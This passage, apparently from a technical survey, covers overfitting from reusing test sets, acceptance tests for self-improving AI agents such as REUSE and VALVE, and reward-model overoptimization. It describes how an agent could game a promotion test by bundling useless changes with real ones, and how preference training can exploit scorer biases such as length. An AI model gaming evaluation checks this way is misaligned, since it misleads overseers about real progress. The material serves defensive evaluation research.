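where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ is how many averages the analyst requests in each round. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithms. $K$ is 22 when $\lambda=0.9$ and 458 when $\lambda=0.99$, however many rounds there are.

The proof assumes that the analyst's knowledge has limited precision, like numbers in a computer. An old answer's influence eventually becomes too small to register, so the analyst acts only on recent answers. A similar result holds for analysts who form their opinions early and give later answers less and less weight. Some versions of gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, satisfy these conditions.

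Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that a claim about researchers' short memories seems impossible to test. The claim also gives no way to recognize overfitting.

### Strategies with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang propose a different explanation, based on how much information someone would need to reproduce a model. They imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The referee has the training data and knows everything published before falling asleep, but nothing since. If $k$ bits of instructions are enough for the referee to reproduce the model, the bit-counting argument limits the error in the model's test score to roughly $\sqrt{k/N}$ for $N$ test examples.

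The instructions don't have to include the model's millions of parameters, because the referee can retrain the model from a new random start. They can include "Train with momentum 0.9" without explanation, since momentum was established before ImageNet. But they have to explain batch normalization, which came later and may have become popular because it scored well on these test sets.

Arora and Zhang's description of ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether the referee already knew an earlier model, AlexNet. ResNet-152's five best guesses missed the correct label for 4.5% of the test images. The shortest and longest descriptions give upper limits of 7.4% and 9.5% on its true error rate, so reusing the test set could have lowered the measured error by at most 3 to 5 points.

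### An experiment with research agents

An AI agent can start again with no memory of a test set, which a human researcher can't do. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the sleeping referee idea experimentally. An explorer agent repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a hidden validation set. Whenever the score reached a new best, a second agent summarized the strategy in a short prompt. A fresh reproducer agent then had to train a model using only that prompt and the training data. All the agents were instances of Claude Opus.

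The eight tasks were income prediction, synthetic gene data, sentiment classification, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modeling and reward modeling. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, a reproducer with a prompt of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) matched the explorer's validation score to within 5%. The three failures were on the image classification tasks, and 64-token prompts did no better overall.

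The 5% margin makes this result less impressive on some tasks. With an empty prompt, reproducers averaged 91.1% accuracy on sentiment classification and 79.2% on income prediction, already within 5% of the best models in the one-bit version of the experiment, described below, which reached 94.3% and 81.9%. The gene data is a stronger test, because reproducers averaged 62% without a prompt, compared with 75% for the best model. In a longer series of tests on language modeling, performance held steady down to 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8.

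In the reward-modeling task, agents trained a small scorer based on GPT-2, and reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints. But the experiment did not then optimize a language model against that scorer, so it shows only that agents can develop a scorer without overfitting the held-out comparisons.

The experimenters also limited the explorer's feedback to one bit per submission, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, with three runs per task, explorers with one-bit feedback did at least as well on fresh data as explorers that received full scores. Most of the useful feedback was apparently coarse, since the explorers were often choosing between strategies with clearly different results.

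One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Suppose the agent may submit $T$ models. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the $j$th improvement there are at most

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possible records of which submissions were improvements. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to every possible record, limits the difference between validation and true accuracy to

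$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the allowed chance of failure at that checkpoint. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence for all seven together. There are about 14 million possible records by then, so the 50 bits of feedback contain only about 24 bits of information. A sharper formula for classification reduces the last limit to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The actual differences on the five classification tasks were between 0 and 1.9 points.

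The guarantee for prompts is much weaker because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible. It allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, not to the explorer's.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the method fail. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the validation score. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38. They also fell that far short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, a false alarm rate of 9%.

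The agents in this test had trained on the validation examples, which is the crudest way to overfit. The reproducers did not have those examples and were told to ignore any advice about using them, so it is not surprising that they lost the advantage. The test doesn't show whether short prompts would also expose the slow overfitting that comes from receiving thousands of ordinary scores.

Validation scores can also overstate a research agent's progress when the agent isn't cheating. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents change the features, the model or the training data, then scored the selected versions once on test labels the search had never used. On one group of tasks, changes to the model improved validation scores by 4.1% but test scores by only 0.3%. On another, adding outside data improved validation scores by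 2.2% but made test scores 1.9% worse. Other changes did carry over, and choosing the most promising kind of change for each task improved average test scores by 1.1% to 4.2% across the three groups.

Ning and colleagues suspect that selection on small validation sets explains the model result, and that the outside data came from a different distribution. An instruction to add a particular dataset can be very short, so a short description does not guarantee that a change will help on different data.

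### What carries over to preference optimization

Some decisions in preference optimization are much like benchmark reuse. Suppose a developer compares language models trained with 20 different recipes, perhaps with different KL penalties, by their average proxy scores on 5,000 new prompts. Identifying the recipe that scored highest takes only 4.3 bits. If the developer fixed the recipes in advance and scores lie between 0 and 1, all 20 averages are within 0.026 of their long-run values with 95% confidence.

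What one of those language models learned from its scores has no obvious short description that leaves out the scorer. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. A much shorter description would be "the result of running PPO for 1,000 steps against a particular scorer", but only someone who has that scorer could follow it. The sleeping referee has to work without the test set, and therefore without the scorer, which takes the test set's place here.

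Counting the scores doesn't give a useful guarantee either. If training uses 100,000 scores of ten bits each, the language model could learn up to a million bits from them. The counting argument then requires about 140 million training prompts to guarantee that the model's average score on them is within 0.05 of its long-run average. The argument therefore can't rule out overfitting, though it doesn't prove that the model overfits.

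The other explanations also give little protection during training. Successive versions of a language model are very similar, but many small updates can take it far from where it started. A reward model returns a precise number for each response, which reveals more than learning that one of a thousand possible answers is wrong. The language model also has to retain what it learned from early scores, so the analyst who forgets earlier results is a poor comparison. Each update uses a gradient with one component per parameter, so $d$ in Zrnic and Hardt's formula would be in the billions.

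Reinforcement learning is therefore more like the stress test, where agents trained directly on the validation examples, than like choosing among finished models. Repeatedly editing a response is also closer to the worst case if the search uses the exact scores.

| Use of the scorer | Most information the search can use | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 20 recipes | 4.3 bits | Benchmark reuse |
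| 50 one-bit comparisons, at most seven improvements | 24 bits | Benchmark reuse |
| Best-of-100 on one prompt | 6.6 bits | Choosing one finished model |
| Building a response from 1,000 scores | 10,000 bits | Majority-vote attack |
| Reinforcement learning with 100,000 scores | 1,000,000 bits | Training on the test set |

The last two rows again assume ten bits per score. They are upper limits, and a search may use far less.

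Even the uses in the first two rows are safe only from chance errors, such as an unlucky set of prompts. A systematic bias can have a short description. "Write longer answers" fits into 32 tokens, and if the scorer overrates length, a reproducer that follows this advice will get the same inflated score as the explorer. The benchmark studies could not have found this problem, because they tested models on fresh examples with the same kind of labels. A new scorer trained on fresh comparisons would probably not reveal it either if the annotators preferred longer answers.

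## Limiting what each query reveals

The majority-vote attack works because the leaderboard shows whether each random guess scored above or below 50%. An honest contestant hardly needs to know this, because most submissions aren't improvements. A leaderboard could therefore withhold ordinary results and report only a clear improvement or a sign of overfitting.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that lets an analyst check results against a holdout without seeing it. The analyst has the training data and can use it in any way. The program has both datasets, a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. It starts by adding random noise to $T$. It then handles each query, such as a request for a classifier's accuracy, in four steps:

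1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, it computes the average on the training data and on the holdout, and adds fresh noise to the already noisy threshold.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than this threshold, it returns the training average exactly.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise, subtracts one from the budget, and draws new noise for $T$.

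Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a classifier is 70% accurate on the training data and 68% on the holdout, the analyst will probably receive 70%. If it is only 60% accurate on the holdout, the analyst receives roughly 60%, and the budget falls by one.

The budget falls only when the program detects overfitting, because its other answers reveal very little. In those other cases it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed without it, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average was close. Replacing one of the $n$ holdout records changes the difference between the two averages by at most $1/n$ for any query. Shifting the noisy threshold by $1/n$ offsets all of these changes at once, so one draw of noise can protect any number of "close enough" answers. The whole procedure is differentially private with $\varepsilon=2B/(\sigma n)$, which does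 not depend on the number of queries.

The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than $n^2$. But the constants are very large. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout points just to catch overfitting once. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use and chose much weaker noise for their experiment.

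In that experiment, the training set and the holdout each had 10,000 points with 10,000 attributes, and none of the attributes was related to the yes-or-no labels. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 attributes pass this test by chance. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of the selected attributes. With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

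With a threshold of 0.04 and Gaussian noise of 0.01, Thresholdout prevented this overfitting to the holdout. Its reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because it returns the training average whenever that is within about four points of the holdout average. In a second version of the experiment, 20 attributes were weakly predictive, and the best possible classifier would have been right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

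Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which needs no noise. The analyst may submit any yes-or-no test of the holdout, for example whether the attributes selected on the holdout largely match those selected on the training data. The program answers up to $m$ tests and stops after $B$ of them have signaled a problem. If $m=1{,}000$ and $B=3$, a full record of the answers fits in 28 bits. With 10,000 points and a tolerance of 0.05, the bit-counting argument keeps the chance of a misleading result below one in a trillion. SparseValidate signals a problem but doesn't supply a corrected value.

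### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses a similar idea for competition leaderboards. If a submission beats the best displayed score by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, it displays the old best score again.

This defeats the majority-vote attack because hardly any random guess beats the best one so far by the margin. The contestant sees the same number hundreds of times and can't tell which guesses were slightly better than chance. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ improvements, and a complete record of the leaderboard has a short description. The bit-counting argument then limits the error after $k$ submissions to about

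$$\left(\frac{\ln (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. With 10,000 labels, 95% confidence and the best choice of margin, the constants in their proof for the Ladder limit its error to 16 percentage points after 1,000 submissions and 19 after a million. This bound is loose, but it grows slowly with the number of submissions. The Ladder can avoid the usual limit of about $n^2$ adaptive queries because it has to be accurate only about the best submission so far.

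The organizer has to choose the margin. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version without one, which displays a score only if it is a statistically significant improvement. They ran it on the real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality, and the resulting ranking was close to Kaggle's own, with no significant differences.

A contestant with several accounts gets a separate series of best scores for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

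### Promotion decisions without scores

The Ladder still displays a score after each improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, which returns a decision without any scores. It is designed for AI agents that repeatedly modify a program and keep the changes that do well on a fixed benchmark. In each round, the agent proposes $K$ candidates. REUSE compares each with the current version on the same $n$ evaluation tasks, promotes at most one, and tells the agent which one, if any, it promoted.

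A promotion is false if the new version is no better than the old one on the whole population of tasks. REUSE keeps the chance of even one false promotion in the entire run below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%. To do this, it accounts for every history of decisions that could have led to the current round.

If there have been $p$ promotions before round $t$, they could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates. For each of these histories, the agent's next candidates don't depend on the evaluation data in any other way, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE therefore divides the error budget over all the comparisons that could arise, and gives each one

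$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spread the budget over all possible rounds and numbers of promotions, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$.

Take round 11 of a run with two earlier promotions, $K=8$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The two promotions could have fallen in 45 pairs of rounds and gone to 64 pairs of candidates, which makes 2,880 histories. With eight new candidates for each, there are 23,040 possible comparisons. The budget for one of them is

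$$\delta_{11,2}=\frac{0.05}{132\times12\times23{,}040}\approx1.4\times10^{-9}$$

REUSE uses half of this for the promotion test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The test ignores tasks on which both versions pass or both fail. Suppose there are 2,000 tasks and the two versions get different results on 200. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of those 200 with probability at most one half. To be promoted, it has to win at least 143 of them, a lead of 4.3 percentage points over all 2,000 tasks. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require only 113 wins, or a lead of 1.3 points.

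This strictness matters because promotion decisions also leak information about the evaluation data. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that attaches a random, useless change to a tiny real improvement. If REUSE's test were too lenient, the agent could infer from each promotion that the useless change happened to do well on the evaluation tasks. It could then combine many such changes into a candidate that passes without any real improvement. This is the majority-vote attack carried out through promotions. For one class of tests, Sun and colleagues proved that the required evidence must grow with the number of promotions at about the rate REUSE uses.

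### What the test of REUSE found

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE and seven other rules on a program that predicts whether a patch of land has a certain type of forest. A language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and there were 30 runs per rule. A further 50,000 examples, which no rule could use, showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. With 2,000 evaluation examples, four of the rules gave these results:

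| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain in accuracy (points) | Overstatement of final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best of K if it improves at all | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni: divide 5% evenly over all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

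About a fifth of the best-of-K rule's promotions were false, but the worst one lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points, and the final program was as good as REUSE's. The reused examples overstated the final gain by less than half a point under all eight rules. As in the studies of old benchmarks, ordinary reuse without an attacker caused only mild overfitting. REUSE's guarantee matters most when a single bad promotion would do serious harm, for example if every promoted version goes straight to users.

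REUSE's large lead over Bonferroni comes mainly from the use of drafts rather than from its formula. In the main runs, the language model built up a draft on separate development data and submitted it to the evaluation set only about four times per run. A fourth submission that follows three promotions has a budget of $0.05/400$, half of which, 0.00006, goes to the promotion test. The Bonferroni rule tested up to eight small changes in every round, at a level of 0.00003 each. When Sun and colleagues ran REUSE without drafts, testing one candidate every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than Bonferroni. With 10,000 examples, the difference nearly disappeared, with a true gain of 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni.

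The guaranteed lower bounds on total progress were also far below the actual gain. With 2,000 examples, the bounds for each promotion added up to 0.9 points on average. Comparing the final version directly with the starting one gave a bound of 3.1 points, because it required only one allowance for chance.

### Other acceptance tests for self-improving agents

An anytime-valid test stays valid even if someone checks the results after every comparison and stops whenever they like. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with one dollar and backs the candidate at fair odds in each comparison. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The test can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches that amount.

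*PACE* (2026) applies such a test to each proposed change to an agent, using few comparisons when a change is obviously good and more when the difference is small. It limits the chance of accepting a useless change to 5% for each decision, not for the whole run, so about ten of 200 useless changes would pass. It also doesn't correct for candidates that depend on earlier results from the same data. The paper reports that a run-wide correction sometimes missed the real improvement because it was so cautious.

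Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, sets an error budget for the whole run and gives each new change a smaller share of it. Sengupta acknowledges that it is an open question whether this limit still holds when the agent adapts its proposals to earlier results. Sengupta left this test out of the live software experiments because it took too long.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, allow for this dependence by counting possible histories, much as REUSE does. Their agent, VALVE, saves written advice while it fixes software, and keeps new advice only if it raises the success rate on 50 reused tasks by at least two points. They tested it with three language models on roughly 1,000 tasks in each of four software projects. With this check, the average final gain was 14.9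 points and the average drop from the best result to the final one was 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 and 6.1 points without it. These measurements are more informative than the theorem's guarantee, which is weak because 50 tasks are very few. With the variance that Li and colleagues assume, the theorem guarantees only that the first accepted update lowers the success rate by no more than about 12 points.

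All of these tests can miss a loss in one category of task if the average does not fall, so *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) also checks every category. In its experiments, a language model edited prompts. In 13 of 30 runs without the category check, a category got substantially worse at some point even though the average rose. The category had always recovered by the end of the run, so testing only the final prompt would have missed the loss.

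Comparing each category only with the current version lets small losses add up. If the rule tolerates a loss of two points per update, ten updates can cost a category 20 points. Hamm and Zhang compare each category with the starting version or with its best level so far. None of their 30 runs with either check lost a category. If there are five categories, 20 decisions, about 1,900 new pass-or-fail tasks per category for each decision, and a tolerance of two points, then with 95% confidence no category ever falls more than 12 points below its start.

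| Method | What the guarantee covers | Does it hold if candidates depend on earlier results from the same data? |
|---|---|---|
| *PACE* | Each decision separately | No |
| Sengupta | All decisions in a run | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues | Possible loss from every accepted update | Yes, if the agent learns only the verdicts |
| Sun and colleagues | Every promotion in a run | Yes, if the agent learns only the decisions |
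| Hamm and Zhang | The average and, with a fixed comparison, every category | Yes, if the agent learns only the decisions or each test uses new data |

### A promotion test for preference optimization

A developer could use the same approach to decide which version of a language model to keep. Training against the frozen scorer would continue as usual, and the developer would save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from time to time. Human comparisons that play no part in training would then decide whether a new checkpoint replaces the current best one:

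1. Use the proxy score and a set of development prompts to nominate a checkpoint.
2. Draw new prompts from the population that matters, and have both the nominee and the current best checkpoint respond to each one.
3. Ask people which response is better, without telling them which model wrote it.
4. Promote the nominee if it wins significantly more than half of the comparisons, and give the training process only the verdict.

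The number of comparisons depends mainly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. Suppose the developer plans to test $m$ checkpoints and accepts a 5% chance of any false promotion, so each test has a level of $a=0.05/m$. To have a 90% chance of promoting a checkpoint that wins a share $w$ of comparisons, each test needs about

$$N=\left(\frac{z_a+1.28}{2w-1}\right)^2$$

comparisons, not counting ties. Here $z_a$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $a$.

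| Checkpoints tested | Comparisons per test to detect a 60% win rate | 55% win rate | 52% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 330 | 1,300 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 420 | 1,700 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 520 | 2,100 | 13,100 |

Testing 20 checkpoints instead of five increases the number of comparisons each test needs by less than a third, while detecting a win rate of 52% instead of 55% multiplies it by six. At 55%, 20 tests need about 33,000 comparisons in total. Nominating fewer checkpoints saves a lot of work, as it did for REUSE.

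These figures assume new prompts for every test. A developer who reused the prompts would have to account for every possible history of results. With 20 tests and a rule to stop after the fifth promotion, 21,699 different comparisons could arise, so each test at 55% would need about 3,400 human judgments, or 69,000 in total. Reuse makes sense for a benchmark that a program can grade for free, but here people have to judge each new checkpoint's responses anyway. New prompts cost little by comparison, and they make it unnecessary to count histories. They also make it safe to reveal a finished test's detailed results, provided that its prompts never appear in a later test.

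Such a test would catch ordinary overoptimization. If a model's true reward follows the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, it peaks at a gain of 1.8 points and a KL divergence of 20 nats. A checkpoint far beyond the peak would lose to one near it, however high its proxy score. The test would usually stop promoting checkpoints before the peak, though. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points under the Bradley–Terry model, if the lead is the same on every prompt. Once the current checkpoint has gained 1.6 points, at about 6.4 nats, no later checkpoint can lead it by more than 0.2 points. The developer would keep nearly 90% of the possible gain, at about a third of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak.

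Checking each important kind of prompt separately would catch losses that don't show up in the overall win rate. For example, a model that refused harmless medical questions might still win overall if such questions were rare.

Human comparisons can also produce cycles, which benchmark scores can't. Suppose a third of people rank three checkpoints A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Hamm and Zhang point out that a rule based on such majorities can cycle forever, even with perfect measurements. Requiring each nominee to beat the starting model as well would at least prevent a series of promotions from ending with a model people like less, but each test would then need a second set of comparisons.

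### What the test does not protect

The promotion test protects the choice between checkpoints but not the training that produces them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and a run might use 100,000 scores. If the scorer overrates long answers, training still pushes the model toward longer answers. The test can reject the resulting checkpoints, but it doesn't correct the scores used in training. If every later checkpoint is worse, the developer has to keep an early one.

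Applying the Ladder to the scorer would not solve this. A program that edits one response could work with a scorer that reports only clear improvements, but reinforcement learning relies on differences between ordinary responses, which the Ladder hides. The Ladder's margin also filters out small, random fluctuations, but the most harmful scorer errors are large and repeatable, so a badly overrated response would easily exceed the margin.

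Less feedback can still slow the search. In the linear example, 1,000 exact scores let an adaptive search raise the scorer error by $31.6s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose the search instead receives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which at most ten are "yes". There are about $e^{54}$ possible records of answers, so Russo and Zou's bound limits the average error to $s\sqrt{2\times54}$, or $10.4s$. But the restriction also slows the search for real quality, because the answers don't separate quality from scorer error.

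Using a second reward model instead of human comparisons would make the promotion test almost free, but much weaker. Suppose that quality accounts for 64% of the variance in the first scorer's scores, errors that both scorers share for 27%, and the first scorer's own errors for 9%. If best-of-100 gains 2.5 points on the first scorer, it will gain about 2.3 on the second, although the true gain is only 1.6. The second scorer therefore reveals only about 0.2 of the 0.9 points of error in the first scorer's measured gain.

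Human judges can share errors with the scorer too, especially if they are the same people whose choices trained it. Giving the judges more time, reference material or a way to check facts would make each comparison more expensive but a better measure of quality.

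## Adding noise and softening the choice

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring response even if it leads the next one by a thousandth of a point. A softer rule would usually pick a high-scoring response, but not always the top one. Adding random noise to the scores produces such a rule, and noise can also make a procedure differentially private. Jain and colleagues argue that the same noise can both protect the privacy of the people whose judgments trained the scorer and prevent overoptimization.

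### From noise to softmax weights

Gumbel noise of scale $\sigma$ is a random number that falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t/\sigma})$. Suppose a program adds a separate draw of this noise to each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest total. Candidate $i$ then wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat r_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j/\sigma}}$$

This is called softmax selection. It arises because all the totals fall below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t/\sigma}\sum_j e^{\hat r_j/\sigma})$. Each candidate contributes $e^{\hat r_j/\sigma}$ to the sum, and its chance of having the highest total is its share of that sum.

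For three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the chances are:

| Noise scale | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 32% | 24% |

As the number of candidates grows, the chance of returning a response approaches its probability under the starting model times $e^{\hat r/\sigma}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution maximizes the average score minus $\sigma$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, so noise of scale $\sigma$ imitates an RLHF penalty of weight $\sigma$ without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows how many samples this takes. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the limit and the actual output is at most

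$$\frac1n\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}\right)$$

To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 nats, one needs 138 samples when $\sigma=0.5$, about 3,700 when $\sigma=0.2$ and about 550,000 when $\sigma=0.1$.

Gaussian noise doesn't have this limit. The gaps between the largest Gaussian draws shrink as candidates are added, so the noise matters less, and Jain and colleagues note that the rule turns back into ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues soften the choice without adding noise. They draw a number from a Poisson distribution, add one, generate that many candidates, and keep the best. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average score.

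### What softening does to the error

In the earlier Gaussian example, quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. With many candidates, softmax selection raises the average score by $1/\sigma$, and 36% of the rise is error, just as in best-of-n. With $\sigma=0.4$, the gain stops at 2.5 points, which is about what best-of-100 achieves, while best-of-10,000 would gain 3.9.

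Softening therefore limits the error to 0.9 points here, but it also limits the true gain to 1.6. This is harmful if errors are independent and Gaussian, because true reward would have kept rising without softening, but it can help if true reward would otherwise have fallen. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty had a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where it amounted to stopping early.

Jain and colleagues write in their main text that the error of best-of-n grows without bound like $s/\log n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors. This must be a misprint, since $s/\log n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The proof in their appendix gives $s\sqrt{\log n}$, which agrees with the Gaussian averages of $2.5s$ for 100 samples and $3.9s$ for 10,000. With Gumbel noise, the error instead levels off at $s^2/\sigma$.

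Softmax selection protects much less against a rare, very large error. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer overrates one of 1,000 candidates, a response of average quality, by 10 points. With $\sigma=1$, that response has a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while the other 999 have a combined weight of about 1,650, so the program returns the overrated response 93% of the time.

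Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the scores avoids the worst failures of KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors. If the program in this example counted every score above 4 as 4, it would return the overrated response only 3% of the time.

### When privacy costs nothing

Jain and colleagues' first method, private best-of-n, is best-of-n with Gumbel noise. To set the noise, a developer needs the scorer's sensitivity $\Delta$, the most that changing one person's data could change any score. Such a change multiplies a candidate's softmax weight by at most $e^{\Delta/\sigma}$ and divides the sum of all the weights by at most the same factor. The chance of returning any candidate therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\Delta/\sigma}$. Noise of scale $\sigma=2\Delta/\varepsilon$ makes the choice for one prompt private at level $\varepsilon$.

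The noise also affects quality. Let $\varepsilon_{RM}$ be the scorer's typical error, the square root of its mean squared error, and let $C^*$ be the coverage coefficient from the earlier regret bound. With enough candidates, and leaving out constants, their bound on the loss compared with a better policy is

$$\sigma C^*+\frac{\varepsilon_{RM}^2}{\sigma}+\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon_{RM}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring useful differences between scores, and the second is the cost of exploiting errors. They are equal when $\sigma=\varepsilon_{RM}/\sqrt{C^*}$, which corresponds to a privacy level of

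$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{2\Delta\sqrt{C^*}}{\varepsilon_{RM}}$$

In their example, $\varepsilon_{RM}=0.35$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $C^*=2$, so the noise scale that gives the best bound is about 0.25, and $\varepsilon^*$ is about 0.8. That noise scale provides enough privacy for a developer whose limit on $\varepsilon$ is above 0.8. A stricter limit of 0.4 would require twice as much noise and make the bound worse.

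But noise that minimizes a bound on the loss doesn't necessarily minimize the loss. The proof assumes Gaussian errors, and its formula for the error after selection also requires them to be independent of quality. Under these assumptions, less noise always gives a higher true reward, so privacy lowers the true reward, and the assumptions can't support Jain and colleagues' claim that private best-of-n eventually achieves a higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The bound in the example is also about 1.5 points, which is too large to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

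Softening can help when errors depend on quality, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the simple formula for $\varepsilon^*$ no longer holds in that case. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-regularized distribution can miss the best possible guarantee whatever the value of $\sigma$, so no noise level would make private best-of-n optimal for every scorer.

The sensitivity of 0.1 is also an assumption. In their privacy calculations, Jain and colleagues set $\Delta$ to the scorer's whole range because they had no tighter limit on one person's influence. If the example's scores ran from 0 to 1, the same choice would raise $\varepsilon^*$ to 8, and one person's data could then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000.

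### InferenceTimePessimism

Since $C^*$ is unknown in practice, a developer can't calculate $\varepsilon^*$ or tell whether privacy is free. Jain and colleagues' second method therefore sets the softness of the choice separately from the privacy noise. It builds on InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious selection rule that Huang and colleagues designed to reach the best possible guarantee. For scores between 0 and $R$ and a chosen softness $\beta$, the rule works as follows:

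1. Draw $n$ responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $c$ at which the average of $\max(0,\hat r-c)$ over these responses equals $\beta$.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Reject any that score below $c$, and accept each of the others with probability $(\hat r-c)/(R-c)$.
4. Return the first accepted response. If none of $n$ responses is accepted, return one more draw without checking its score.

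Suppose the starting model writes responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 equally often, and that $R=1$ and $\beta=0.3$. The cutoff is then 0.3, because the three excesses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 average 0.3. The program has an 86% chance of accepting a response that scores 0.9 and a 43% chance of accepting one that scores 0.6, and it never accepts one that scores 0.3. An accepted response scores 0.9 two-thirds of the time and 0.6 one-third of the time. Softmax selection with $\sigma=0.3$ also picks the best response 67% of the time, but it still picks the worst one 9% of the time.

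More importantly, the chance of returning a response rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. For the 1,000 candidates that include one overrated by 10 points, with $\beta=1$, the cutoff is about −0.9, and the overrated response has about a 1% chance of being returned, compared with 93% under softmax selection. The rule still raises average quality by about 0.8 points.

Linear weights also need fewer samples. Approximating the KL-regularized distribution by rejection sampling can take on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ draws, while Huang and colleagues' rule takes about $R/\beta$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these come to roughly 22,000 draws and 10 draws.

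With $\beta=\varepsilon_{RM}/\sqrt{C^*}$ and enough samples, the rule's loss is within a constant factor of the smallest loss any method can guarantee, and adding samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. Quality can still fall as $n$ grows if it was better than the guarantee at smaller $n$. In Huang and colleagues' test with 8,192 samples, the rule raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.9% with the weakest scorer, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest scorer, the rule raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n's 13.1%.

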